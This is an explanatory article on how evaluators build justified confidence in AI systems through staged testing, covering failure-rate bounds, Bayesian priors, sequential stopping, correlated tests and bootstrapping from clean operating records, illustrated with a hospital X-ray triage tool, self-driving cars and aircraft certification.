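# How evaluators come to trust an AI system through staged testing

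## What evaluators test and what it means to trust a system

Staged testing is a way of deciding whether people can rely on an AI system. Evaluators, the people or bodies who judge test results against stated criteria, first try the system where its mistakes would do little harm. If it does well, they test it again in a setting with more users or higher stakes. Self-driving car companies, hospitals that buy diagnostic software, and developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI systems) all work this way. The practice is older than AI, and air forces have put new aircraft through a fixed sequence of tests for some seventy years. Staging means that no one has to rely entirely on a single verdict. But it is harder to know how much evaluators can infer from a good result at one stage about the next, where the cases differ and the possible harm is greater.

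Suppose a hospital is considering software to flag urgent chest X-rays. The software examines each image as it arrives and moves urgent ones, such as those showing a collapsed lung, to the top of the radiologist's list. A failure is an urgent case that the software doesn't flag, and the hospital wants fewer than one such failure per 1,000 urgent cases. Software that flagged every image would never miss an urgent case, so the hospital also needs a separate limit on false alarms, with its own tests.

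### The model, the agent and the deployed system

The hospital has to decide what it is testing. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three nested levels. The model is the trained AI that interprets an input and selects a response. An agent adds the software around the model: memory, tools, and a loop that lets it take one step after another. The deployed system adds the people who operate it and their organisation.

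In the hospital, the model is the trained network that gives each X-ray a score. Ordinary software fetches the images, compares each score with a threshold and reorders the list. This software doesn't pursue a goal over several steps, so it hardly counts as an agent. A program that could also order a follow-up scan would be closer to one. The deployed system includes the radiologist, the list on her screen and the hospital's rule about how soon she must open a flagged image.

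The same weakness causes different harm depending on how a model is used. In *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), Singapore's AI Safety Institute notes that a general-purpose model may invent a historical fact, a customer-service chatbot may invent a refund policy, and a more autonomous version of the chatbot may pay out the wrong refund. Failures can also arise between parts that each seem to work. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) describes a hypothetical maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure. A language model presents the procedure as current and a technician follows it, although no single component has obviously broken.

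*Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy* (Tate, 2021) reports that AI aids for medical imaging helped physicians identify cancers in controlled experiments, but raised costs in clinics without improving detection rates. One explanation is that people behave differently when they know they are in an experiment. If that is right, the experiments tested the same software that the clinics used but not the same system, because the system includes how physicians use the software.

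### Testing, evaluation and the decision to field

People often use "testing" to mean three different jobs. As Richard and colleagues use the terms, testing produces data about a system's behaviour under stated conditions, and evaluation judges those data against stated criteria. An authority, typically outside the test organisation, then decides whether to field the system by weighing that judgement alongside operational need, cost and schedule.

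Suppose a medical physicist tests the software by running 5,000 stored X-rays through it and recording which ones it flags. A clinical safety committee then evaluates the software by comparing its misses with the target. The medical director decides whether to install it, and she must also consider her budget and a shortage of radiologists. She may reject a system that met the target because it costs too much, or accept one that fell short because urgent patients currently wait until morning. The hospital's decision therefore doesn't show whether the software met the target.

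The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the US Department of the Air Force, reports one speaker's view that a system may sometimes perform so well that leaders must field it without fully trusting it.

### Reliability and the probability of failure per use

Reliability is the probability that a system does its intended job without failure over a stated amount of use under stated conditions. A claim that leaves out the failure, the amount of use or the conditions has no definite meaning. For a system that handles separate cases, engineers usually start with a smaller quantity, the probability of failure per use: the chance that the system fails on one randomly chosen case from its real use. The reliability literature calls this the probability of failure on demand. (A car in motion has no natural "case", so engineers count failures per mile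 or per hour instead.) In slightly simplified notation, the formula in Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, is

p = Σ P(x) × F(x)

Here x ranges over every case the system might meet, P(x) is the share of real use made up of case x, and F(x) is 1 if the system fails on that case and 0 if it does not. The sum is therefore the total share of real use in which the system fails. Together, the shares P(x) form the operational profile, which describes the cases the system meets in real use and how often each occurs.

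For the hospital, a use is one urgent X-ray, and the target is a probability of failure, p, below 0.001. If cases are independent and p stays constant, the probability of handling n cases without a failure is (1 − p) to the power n. A system exactly at the hospital's limit would have about a 37% chance of handling 1,000 urgent cases without a miss, so patients could still come to harm under this strict target.

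Because p depends on the mix of cases, the same software can be more reliable in one hospital than in another. Suppose it misses one in 200 small collapsed lungs and one in 5,000 of all other urgent findings. In a hospital where small collapsed lungs make up a tenth of urgent cases, it misses 0.68 per 1,000 urgent cases, which is within the target. Where they make up three tenths, it misses 1.64 per 1,000, which exceeds the target. This is what Zhao means by calling reliability specific to the user.

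A count of known faults is a poor guide to reliability because some faults cause failures far more often than others. Zhao cites Adams's study of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years on average. Removing 100 such faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2. Testers who want to find faults therefore look for hard and suspicious cases, while testers who want to measure reliability draw cases in the proportions of real use. A radiologist who tests the software on the fifty strangest images in her archive may learn a good deal about what to repair but almost nothing about its miss rate. One set of tests can serve both purposes, but only if the analyst reweights the results to match real use.

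A higher capability score similarly does not guarantee reliability, a term writers define in different ways. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, divide it into consistency across repeated runs, robustness to changed conditions, predictability of failure, and safety, meaning limited harm. They tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. This shows that a system's benchmark score can rise while the system still succeeds at a task on one run and fails at the same task on another. It does not show that the probability of failure per use stayed the same, because their measures deliberately exclude raw accuracy.

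An evaluator's confidence about the miss rate is separate from the miss rate itself. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020) classes the probability of failure as "uncertainty in the world", while confidence in a claimed figure builds up through operational data. An evaluator might be 90% confident that the software misses fewer than one urgent case in 1,000. More tests could raise that confidence without improving the software.

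### A doctor who relies on a system she distrusts

It is three in the morning, and the hospital has no radiologist on site until eight. A doctor in the emergency department has not trusted the X-ray software since she saw it miss a collapsed lung. She still opens the X-rays it flags first and leaves the others for the morning, because her only alternative is to work through them in order of arrival, which would be worse.

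A person can rely on an AI system without trusting it. Relying on it means acting on its output without fully checking it, while trust, if it is an attitude, is a settled expectation that the system will do its job. The *Trust* entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Richard Holton's view that to rely on something happening is to plan around the supposition that it will, which a person can do while doubting it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of studies of people making decisions with AI advice, likewise notes that someone may have to rely on a system they do not trust highly.

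Trustworthiness is a property of the system and does not depend on the doctor's opinion. Under Tate's working definition, a system is trustworthy if it dependably does its job well and avoids doing undesirable things when used correctly, and if the people who work with it can be depended on to use it correctly. The last condition, which is easy to forget, would rule out a self-driving car that suddenly asked a driver to take over who had had nothing to do for hours.

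Justified confidence is the degree of belief in a system's reliability that the available evidence supports. Suppose the hospital has years of records covering thousands of urgent X-rays, with hardly a miss. The one miss the doctor remembers is then weak evidence, and she distrusts the software more than the evidence justifies. Now suppose all the tests used daytime images from another hospital. Low confidence is then justified, even if the software later proves excellent. She relies on the software to the same degree in both cases, and that may be sensible in both, because she is comparing the software with the alternative.

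Widespread use is weak evidence that a system is reliable. Hundreds of American hospitals deployed the Epic Sepsis Model, a program that warns of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. *When the Algorithm Speaks First* (Hanhart and Zohar, 2026) reports that the model missed 67% of septic patients when Wong and colleagues validated it externally.

Philosophers dispute whether anyone can trust software. Annette Baier held that trust, unlike mere reliance, can be betrayed and not just disappointed. *Limits of trust in medical AI* (2025) applies this distinction to medicine, arguing that AI systems seem the wrong objects for the trust people place in a doctor because they have no goodwill towards patients and no motive to act in their interests. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) takes the opposite view because people do attribute intentions to AI models. It calls trust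 "warranted" when the system's trustworthiness causes it. Hanhart and Zohar use a less demanding definition, in which trust means relying on something while checking it less.

The hospital doesn't need to settle most of this dispute, since its target concerns misses and the evidence about misses is the same on every account. The point about causes does matter, because a doctor who trusts good software because of the maker's logo would trust it just as much after a bad update. Researchers call trust "calibrated" only when it rises and falls with the system's actual reliability.

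### Claim, evidence and argument

A regulator or medical director needs confidence in a system that she can defend to other people. Tate calls a system "assured" when the relevant authorities have enough justified confidence in it to authorise its use in specified contexts. According to Richard and colleagues, justifying that confidence takes a claim about what must hold, evidence that bears on the claim, and an argument for why evidence gathered under particular conditions supports a claim about the system in use. A written case of this kind is called an assurance case, or a safety case when it concerns safety.

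Without the evidence, confidence in the system has no basis, because evaluators have only the vendor's claim in a brochure that it misses fewer than one case per 1,000.

Without a stated claim, testing has no clear aim. The physicist might run 40,000 X-rays through the software and report excellent overall accuracy. If most of them were routine, accuracy could be excellent even if the software missed one urgent case in twenty. Nobody would have counted urgent misses separately, because the test plan never said they were what mattered.

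A missing argument is harder to notice, because the file looks complete. The hospital has its claim and a study with very few misses. The study, though, used another hospital's patients, older X-ray machines and an earlier version of the software. Its result may well carry over, but no one has explained why it should.

Richard and colleagues regard this as the main weakness in current testing of AI agents. They reviewed 240 documented test practices and identified eight underlying assumptions, including that behaviour repeats from run to run and that evidence stays current. They judge that agents weaken all eight, so a developer can satisfy every procedural requirement and still lack grounds for expecting an agent to behave in the field as it did in tests. They analysed methods and did not measure how often such systems fail in service. They think developers can still support narrower claims,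 limited to a bounded set of missions.

### Stages and gates

A stage is a period of testing or limited use with fixed conditions, scale and exposure to harm. A gate is a decision, based on stated criteria, about whether the system may move to the next stage. The National Academies describe aircraft tests that have both stages and gates. Developmental testing checks whether the aircraft is safe to fly and meets its technical specifications. Representative crews then use the aircraft under realistic conditions in operational testing. An aircraft that fails the operational tests goes back to developmental testing.

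A system can reach a stage of testing without meeting the criteria for leaving it. Defence agencies grade new technology on readiness levels from 1, where researchers have observed the basic principles, to 9, where the finished system has worked successfully in its operational environment. Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, point out that an AI model might reach level 7, the level for a prototype in an operational environment, and still fail on inputs unlike its training data. They propose adding explicit gates, one of which is justified confidence.

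The table below shows the usual order of stages in three fields. Developers sometimes overlap or skip stages, and entries in the same row do not carry equal risk.

| Order | Self-driving cars | Medical AI | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Simulation | Developer's stored cases | Tests during training |
| 2 | Closed track | Stored cases from the adopting hospital | Use inside the developer |
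| 3 | Public roads with a safety driver | Silent trial | Tests by outside evaluators |
| 4 | Driverless service in a limited area | Supervised clinical use | Release to selected users |
| 5 | Wider driverless service | Routine use with monitoring | General release |

In a silent trial the software runs on live cases while the hospital withholds its output from the clinicians who make the decisions.

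The National Academies committee expects that continued good performance on low-risk tasks will give users more confidence when they face riskier ones. This is plausible as a prediction about users, but evaluators still have to argue at each gate that the evidence justifies that confidence. Tate observes that every decision point carries its own implied case for proceeding, with different arguments and evidence. To start a silent trial, the hospital needs to show little more than that the software will not disrupt its imaging network or leak patient records. Before it lets the software reorder a doctor's worklist, it needs reason to believe that fewer than one urgent case in 1,000 will go unflagged.

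## How many successful tests support how much confidence

Suppose the hospital runs the X-ray software in a silent trial and the software flags every urgent case. The medical director wants to know how long the trial must last before she can believe the miss rate is below one in 1,000. Dividing misses by cases gives an estimate of zero, however short the trial. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, point out that this estimate is likely to be optimistic, since a system with a small failure rate will often get through a trial without failing. They recommend using a bound instead, which is a claim, at a stated level of confidence, that the failure rate is below some figure.

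### Counting tests without a failure

Take software that only just falls short of the hospital's target, with a miss rate p of exactly 0.001. Its chance of handling n independent urgent cases in a row is, as before, (1 − p) to the power n, and worse software has a smaller chance. The evaluator makes n large enough to bring this chance down to 1 − C, where C is the confidence she wants. Solving for n gives

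n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

To claim with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below p = 0.001, an evaluator needs 2,995 urgent cases without a miss. More generally, after n tests without a failure, the evaluator can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n, because ln(0.05) is close to −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. At that confidence, 300 cases without a miss support only the claim that the system misses fewer than one in 100.

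If 2% of the hospital's chest X-rays are urgent, it must process about 150,000 scans to collect 2,995 urgent ones. At 200 scans a day, that takes two years. Radiologists also have to read all of them carefully, because an unnoticed miss counts as a success.

Raising the confidence to 99% takes relatively few extra cases, for a total of 4,603 urgent cases. But a target miss rate ten times lower takes ten times as many cases. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, report targets of both sizes at the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain. The station's software-based protection system had to fail less than once in 1,000 demands, the same target as the hospital's software, while a hardwired backup had a target of one in 10,000. By the formula, 99% confidence that the backup meets its target takes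 about 46,000 clean tests.

The hospital may prefer a plan that allows one or two misses. It then needs more cases, enough that software with a miss rate right at the limit would still pass only 5% of the time.

| Misses the plan allows | Urgent cases needed | Total scans, if 2% are urgent | Chance that software ten times better than the limit passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 149,750 | 74% |
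| 1 | 4,742 | 237,100 | 92% |
| 2 | 6,294 | 314,700 | 97% |

Allowing one miss therefore adds 1,747 urgent cases to the trial, or about 87,000 scans. The last column shows why a hospital might still accept the longer plan. Under the zero-miss plan, software that misses only one urgent case in 10,000 has a 26% chance of failing. Failing therefore means only that this trial has not shown the software to be good enough.

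### Starting from a prior belief

Unlike the formula, Bayesian methods take account of what the evaluator knew before the trial. The evaluator describes her uncertainty about the miss rate as a probability distribution, the prior, and uses the results to update it. A common choice is the Beta distribution, whose shape depends on two numbers, a and b. These behave roughly like counts of earlier misses and successes, so she updates the prior by adding the new counts to them. After k misses in n cases, a Beta(a, b) prior becomes Beta(a + k, b + n − k).

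Beta(1, 1) treats every miss rate from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. After n cases without a miss, the probability that the miss rate is below p is then

1 − (1 − p)^(n + 1)

This reaches 95% at 2,994 urgent cases, one fewer than before. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) find the same one-test difference for self-driving cars in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. A more favourable prior shortens the trial. Beta(1, 1001), for example, has the same effect as having already seen 1,000 clean cases, so only 1,994 more are needed.

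The two methods give nearly the same numbers but support different claims. Classical 95% confidence describes the test, which software with a miss rate of one in 1,000 or worse would pass at most 5% of the time. Bayesian 95% confidence means there is a 95% probability, given the prior and the results, that the particular software tested has a miss rate below one in 1,000.

A test's confidence level can differ greatly from the probability that a product that passed is adequate. Imagine that vendors submit 100 products, of which 90 have a miss rate of exactly one in 1,000, just short of the target, and ten have a rate of one in 10,000. All take the test of 2,995 cases. About 4.5 of the inadequate products and 7.4 of the good ones pass. About 38% of the products that passed would be inadequate, even though each passed a test at 95% confidence. A director who knows what vendors usually submit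 has good reason to use that knowledge.

An engineer has to state a whole prior distribution for the failure rate, though she can usually defend only a few facts about it. Salako and Zhao compare three Beta priors that all have an average failure rate of one in 10,000. The probability that the true rate is below one in 10,000 is 60% under the first, 63% under the second and 83% under the third. An engineer who could defend only the average would have no grounds for choosing among the three, and after a run with few or no failures the choice may decide the outcome.

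### 275 million miles, or 69 million

A well-known estimate about self-driving cars also uses the zero-failure formula. In 2013, about 1.09 people died on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), calculated that a self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show, with 95% confidence, that its fatality rate was no higher. Depending on the claim being tested, the required distance ranged from hundreds of millions to hundreds of billions of miles, which would have taken the fleets of that time tens or even hundreds of years. They concluded that test-driving alone could not establish safety before the cars went on sale.

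Lorenzo Strigini defends this conclusion in a post that Jones (2025) quotes in the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. He notes that the argument assumes neither the car nor its use changes, and that it holds if accident-free driving is the only evidence.

Aviation has the same problem in a more extreme form. Bishop and colleagues cite the requirement that catastrophic failures occur less than once in a billion flight hours. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating this would take three billion failure-free hours, or some 340,000 years for a single aircraft. Western aviation regulators accept evidence of good development practice rather than asking for a statistical demonstration that software meets this figure. Bishop and colleagues turn to a more modest claim, that no accident will occur over a limited amount of future use.

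Prior confidence can reduce the number of successful tests an evaluator needs, if she can defend that confidence. In *conservative Bayesian inference*, she states the few prior beliefs she can justify, considers every prior distribution consistent with them, and reports the lowest confidence that any of these priors would give after the tests.

Zhao and colleagues apply this to cars. Before road testing, their evaluator is 90% confident that the car is at least 100 times safer than the average human driver. She might base this on a simple safety subsystem that doesn't use machine learning and that engineers can verify by established methods. Her only other assumption about the failure rate is that it cannot be lower than one fatality in 10^15 miles, because a tyre can burst however good the software is.

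If there are no fatalities, the least favourable prior has just two possibilities. It puts 90% on a car exactly 100 times safer than human drivers, and 10% on a car only just more dangerous than they are. (A far more dangerous car would be easier to rule out, because it would probably have killed someone already.) The evaluator's odds that the car is safe enough begin at 9 to 1, and 95% confidence means odds of 19 to 1. Each mile without a fatality shifts the odds slightly towards the safer car, so the distance she needs is approximately

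n = ln(19 / prior odds) / (p − e)

where p is the human fatality rate and e is the rate for the safer car. With prior odds of 9 this gives 69 million miles. If she starts only 10% confident, her prior odds are 1 to 9 and the distance is 476 million miles, well above the classical figure.

The saving from 275 million miles to 69 million is real, but the road tests only raise the evaluator's confidence from 90% to 95%. The first 90% came from the subsystem's verification, so anyone who doubts that verification should also doubt the 69 million figure. Under this prior, no amount of driving could show that the fleet is more than 100 times safer, because the evaluator began with no grounds for believing anything better.

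For the hospital, the same calculation gives 830 urgent cases if the director starts out 90% confident that the miss rate is at most one in 10,000, and 5,710 if she starts out 10% confident.

By the same theorem, a single fatality raises the required distance from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. The least favourable prior changes to one in which a fatality is almost impossible for a good car, so the fatality is strong evidence that the car is bad. The evaluator may not believe this prior, but nothing she stated beforehand rules it out.

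The most cautious prior depends on the claim. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) derives the worst case for a prediction that software will handle its next m uses without failing, which differs from the worst case for a bound on the failure rate. Zhao and colleagues warn that using one claim's worst-case prior to support another claim produces optimistic errors. But as the evaluator can justify more detail about her prior, the cautious answer approaches the one from ordinary Bayesian updating.

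### Stopping when the results look good

All these numbers hold only if the evaluator decided in advance when to stop. Suppose the hospital planned for 2,995 urgent cases without a miss, and the software misses one. The vendor asks to continue to 4,742 cases, where the table allows one miss. Extending the trial gives software whose miss rate is exactly at the limit two ways to pass. It can get through the first 2,995 cases without a miss, with probability 5.0%, or miss one of them and then get through the next 1,747 without a miss, with probability 2.6%. The chance of a false pass therefore rises from 5% to 7.6%. If the hospital would extend the trial again after a second miss, the chance rises to about 9%.

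Checking a test's results repeatedly as data come in, and stopping at the first favourable result, raises the false positive rate of any test with a fixed error rate. With five evenly spaced checks, a conventional 5% test gives a false positive about 14% of the time. Five separate experiments would give at least one false positive 23% of the time. The rate is lower for repeated checks because each one includes the data from earlier checks.

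Checking after every result is much worse. *AV-AIVAT* (2026), a paper on evaluating game-playing agents, simulated 2,000 leaderboard entries from poker results adjusted so that the true effect was zero. Stopping at the first favourable check produced a false claim of an effect in 61% of entries, and half of these claims came within 59 hands. Evaluators of AI models are often tempted to stop early because each query costs money. According to *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026), which tests how well models read stock charts, evaluators routinely do so when budgets run out, a provider withdraws a model or interim results look decisive.

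A sequential test solves this problem by accounting for the repeated looks in advance. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026) recommends Stuart Pocock's method for evaluations that run in batches. With five looks, each has to meet a threshold of about 1.6%, which keeps the overall false-positive rate at 5%. The O'Brien–Fleming method makes the early thresholds far stricter and leaves the last one close to the ordinary threshold, which suits an evaluator who would stop early only for overwhelming results.

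Other methods let evaluators check the results after every case. The hospital's physicist could start a score at 1 and update it after each urgent X-ray, multiplying it by 0.9999/0.999 if the software flags the case and by 0.1 if it misses. Each factor is the probability of that outcome for software that misses one case in 10,000, divided by its probability for software that misses one in 1,000. If the true miss rate is one in 1,000 or worse, the score has at most a one-in-twenty chance of ever reaching 20, no matter how long she continues. She can therefore check the score daily and pass the software when it reaches 20. If the software misses nothing, that takes 3,327 urgent cases, so unlimited checking requires 332 more cases than the fixed plan. Each miss adds about 2,560 correctly flagged cases to the number required.

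*Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference* (Holmes and Walker, 2026) describes a general way to convert an ordinary test into one of this kind. At each step, the evaluator calculates the probability that the planned test will succeed at its full size, assuming no real effect in the data still to come. She stops when that probability is high enough.

A sequential test can still find real effects. In the *AV-AIVAT* simulations, one such test detected a small effect in 81% of entries, after a median of about 960 hands. It detected an effect twice as large in every entry, after a median of 173 hands.

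Many Bayesians would object that the reason for stopping doesn't affect the evidence, so 4,742 cases with one miss should count the same whatever the hospital had planned. That follows if the prior is sound. But an evaluator who uses Beta(1, 1) for convenience, and stops as soon as the probability reaches 95%, will pass software at the limit about as often as a classical evaluator will. A regulator who has to rely on other people's trials has reason to care about that rate.

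### Testing new versions until one passes

A vendor whose software fails the trial will usually revise it and try again. This is fine, and the new version may be better, but it is a mistake to treat the eventual pass as if it came on the first attempt.

A system that fails 1% of the time has a probability of 0.99^100, or 0.37, of passing a test of 100 cases without a failure. If the developer submits five versions, each with different faults but the same 1% failure rate, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.63^5, or 0.90. The developer can then release a version that scored 100 out of 100, even though it fails as often as the others.

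The hospital's longer trial offers better but incomplete protection. Software whose failure rate is right at the limit passes it 5% of the time, so the probability that at least one of five such versions passes is 0.23, and with fourteen versions a pass is more likely than not. If the hospital expects up to five attempts, it can hold the overall risk to 5% by requiring 99% confidence from each, which raises the trial from 2,995 to 4,603 clean cases. It also needs new cases for each attempt, because the old ones are no longer a fair test once a developer has tuned a new version on them.

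The hospital can only make this correction if it knows how many versions failed, and a report that describes only the successful trial omits that number. The failed versions are also evidence about the vendor and should lower anyone's prior confidence in its next version.

### When the tests resemble one another

Suppose the physicist tests 3,000 urgent images, but they come from 300 patients, with ten nearly identical images each. If the software flags a patient's first image, it will almost certainly flag the other nine. She therefore learns about as much as she would from 300 independent cases, and can claim a miss rate below one in 100 rather than one in 1,000.

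Statisticians call such tests positively correlated, meaning that success on one raises the probability of success on the next above the overall success rate. In the extreme case, the tests are so alike that the software passes all of them or fails all of them. Software that misses one urgent case in 1,000 would then pass them all with probability 0.999, whether there were ten tests or ten million.

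No evaluator expects tests that bad, but she may be unable to rule them out. Salako and Zhao studied evaluators who assign a 5% probability to positive correlation. As clean tests accumulate, the confidence such an evaluator can defend rises to a peak and then falls towards zero. If she assumed independence, it would rise steadily towards certainty.

A simplified version of the calculation shows how good results can lower confidence. Say the physicist considers three possibilities before the trial:

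- The software is good, with a miss rate of one in 10,000, and the tests are independent (75%).
- The software is at the limit, with a miss rate of one in 1,000, and the tests are independent (20%).
- The software is at the limit, and the tests are so alike that it passes or fails them all together (5%).

After 3,500 clean cases, she has almost ruled out the second possibility, and her confidence that the software is good has risen from 75% to 90%. But even good software would eventually miss something. It has a 37% chance of getting through 10,000 cases without a miss and a 5% chance of getting through 30,000. Under the third possibility, that the tests could not catch anything, the chance of a clean record stays at 99.9% throughout. Her confidence that the software is good therefore falls to 85% after 10,000 clean cases and 43% after 30,000, by which point the third possibility is more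 likely.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, extend the result to evaluators who can justify only a few facts about their prior. They mention two ordinary ways this could happen: the cases may all have been easy, or the procedure for judging the outputs may be missing errors. In one of their examples, software passes 100,000 tests without a failure. An evaluator who assumes the tests are independent can claim with 99% confidence that the software fails less than once in 20,000 uses. If she allows a 0.35% probability that the tests are positively correlated, and cannot assume the software is fault-free, the best she can claim is a failure rate below one in ten.

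This is a worst case, and long clean runs are not usually bad news. Confidence falls only if the physicist has no reason to think the software could be better than one miss in 10,000. If the 75% applied to software with no faults, a perfect record would never count against it, and her confidence would climb towards 94%. Salako and Zhao think this is possible for simple nuclear protection systems, but not for self-driving software that relies on machine learning. It is more practical to gather evidence about the tests. The physicist can check that the images come from many patients and machines, and have a second radiologist look for misses that the first overlooked.

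A few failures can help build confidence. One failure among thousands of successes shows that the tests are not all alike and that someone can notice a failure. Confidence can then grow towards certainty again, but each further failure means much more testing is required.

### Records that leave out the kind of failure

A log may record that the software failed without recording how. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) examine how this omission affects the assessment of the software. Their example is a monitor in a self-driving car that either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. It can fail by intervening needlessly (a false positive) or by allowing a dangerous manoeuvre (a false negative). The claim being tested covers both kinds of failure together.

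If the monitor has never failed, an evaluator needs the same number of clean decisions whether or not the log records the kind of each failure. After one failure, the numbers can differ enormously. Salako and Muhammad ask how many further clean decisions would restore 95% confidence. In one of their calculations, an evaluator who knows the kind of failure needs about 10 trillion, while an evaluator whose log omits it needs about a thousandth as many. If the evaluator who knows the kind of failure also has no evidence of a minimum rate for each kind, no number of further clean decisions is enough.

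Knowing less about a failure can, counterintuitively, make the evidence look better. Suppose the failure was a false negative. A cautious evaluator has to consider that a good monitor might produce almost no false negatives, with nearly all its rare errors being needless interventions. A single false negative would then be strong evidence that this monitor is not a good one. An evaluator who knows only that the monitor failed once cannot draw that inference, so her calculation comes out more favourable although she is trying to be just as careful.

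The quantities in this example are far beyond those in any hospital's trial, and Salako and Muhammad describe their reliability targets as illustrative. The size of the gap also depends on how little the evaluator knows beforehand about each kind of failure. If the kinds of failure were not recorded, they recommend calculating the confidence for every combination of failures consistent with the log and reporting the lowest. Recording the kind of each failure when it happens takes less work.

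## How success at one stage can justify a larger next stage

Regulators certify new types of aircraft even though no practical test can show that a type will go its whole operating life without a catastrophic failure. A new type may make only about 1,000 flights before it is certified, while the Airbus A320 family had made over 62 million by 2014.

In *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014), Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini argue that certification makes sense as a claim about a much shorter period. Regulators need confidence only in, say, the first six months, when few aircraft of the new type will be flying. If those months pass without a failure, the added evidence can support another six months with a larger fleet. Bishop and colleagues call this "bootstrapping" confidence. They also calculate how much further use a clean record supports at a required probability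 of no accident, and call that amount the *confidence horizon*.

Suppose each clean record supports five times as much further use. The 1,000 test flights would support 5,000 more, and the resulting 6,000 would support another 30,000. After seven such stages the type would have made about 280 million flights.

### What a clean record adds

The calculation starts from a belief about faults. Before a system enters use, evaluators have examined its requirements, design and code. Let P be the probability, given what they found, that the system has no fault that could cause an accident. With probability 1 − P it has such a fault, and it then fails at some unknown rate q. The chance of n uses without an accident is

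P + (1 − P) × (1 − q)^n

The second term shrinks as n grows, but the first does not. An evaluator who is 99% confident that software has no dangerous fault can therefore be at least 99% confident that it will cause no accident in its lifetime, however long that is. But Rushby and colleagues point out that regulators and the public will also want some assurance in case the software does have a fault, and accident-free use can provide it.

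Say the system has completed T uses without an accident, and the evaluator wants to know about the next kT. Let s stand for (1 − q)^T, the chance that a faulty system would have got through the first T uses. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of no accident in the next kT is

R = (P + (1 − P) × s^(k+1)) / (P + (1 − P) × s)

She doesn't know q, so she doesn't know s. As in other conservative Bayesian calculations, she assumes the worst case, which here is the value of s that makes R lowest. That value corresponds to a failure rate low enough to have gone unnoticed so far but high enough to cause trouble later.

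Spreading the remaining 1 − P over several failure rates cannot make the prediction any worse. R is at least some value r exactly when

P × (1 − r) + (1 − P) × average of (s^(k+1) − r × s) ≥ 0

The worst case puts all of the 1 − P on a single rate, because an average is never lower than its lowest term. The evaluator finds that rate by setting the derivative of R to zero, and R at that rate equals (k + 1) × s^k.

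With P = 0.9 and k = 5, the worst value of s is 0.69. A faulty system of this kind had a 69% chance of a clean record so far but only an 11% chance of getting through all six periods. The bound is

R = (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.108) / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.690) = 0.94

An evaluator who started 90% confident that the system had no dangerous fault can therefore be 94% confident that it will have no accident over five times as much use as it has had so far. To reach 95%, she would have needed to start about 92% confident. The table gives the same calculation for other amounts of future use.

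| Future use as a multiple of past use (k) | Lowest probability of no accident if P = 90% | P needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 99.3% | 49.6% |
| 1 | 97.4% | 81.9% |
| 5 | 94.0% | 91.6% |
| 10 | 92.7% | 93.1% |
| 100 | 90.5% | 94.7% |

Over short horizons, an evaluator's confidence can come mostly from the record. An evaluator who thinks a dangerous fault is as likely as not can still be 95% confident that further use will be safe if it lasts a fifth as long as the use so far. If the further use is a hundred times as long as the record, she has to start out 94.7% confident that there is no such fault to end up 95% confident that the use will be safe. Bishop and colleagues accept this limit, noting that confidence about use far beyond the record has to come mostly from what the evaluator believed beforehand.

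### Growing fleets

A regulator plans in months rather than in uses. For a fleet of fixed size this makes no difference: if k is 5, a clean two-month pilot supports the remaining ten months of a year. A growing fleet uses up its horizon faster. If a factory adds cars at a constant rate, the fleet's total use grows with the square of time, because after twice as long there are twice as many cars and each has on average driven for twice as long. At the end of the horizon, total use will be k + 1 times what it is now. If t is the time so far and h is the horizon, then

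(t + h)² = (k + 1) × t²

h = (√(k + 1) − 1) × t

For k = 5, the multiplier is √6 − 1, or about 1.45. One clean year supports about another year and five months, whereas with a fixed fleet it would support five years.

The production rate doesn't affect this result as long as it stays constant, but raising it immediately shortens the horizon. In one example from Bishop and colleagues, a manufacturer opens a second identical production line after five years, and the horizon drops from 7.2 years to 5.8. Exponential growth weakens the argument further. If a fleet's total use doubles every year, it multiplies by six in about 2.6 years no matter how long the record already is, so the horizon never lengthens.

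In their smallest example, a developer is about to test a car on public roads. Simulation and closed-track tests have made the developer 80% confident that the car will have no more than one accident in 100 million kilometres. Such a car has only a 1% chance of crashing during a small test programme of a million kilometres, so treating it as free of faults introduces little error. The developer wants 90% confidence of no accident, which with P = 0.8 allows k = 3.

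One car drives for a month without an accident. That record supports three more car-months of driving, so three cars drive in the second month. They have no accidents either, so the record is now four car-months, which supports another twelve. The developer uses nine of those by running nine cars for a third month. If that month is also free of accidents, the record reaches thirteen car-months, which supports another 39. If the developer stops adding cars, the nine can drive for another 4.3 months.

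In the first month the car has no record, so the worst-case bound is just the prior of 80%, which is below the 90% the developer demands later. Something else has to justify driving that month, perhaps a safety driver who can take over.

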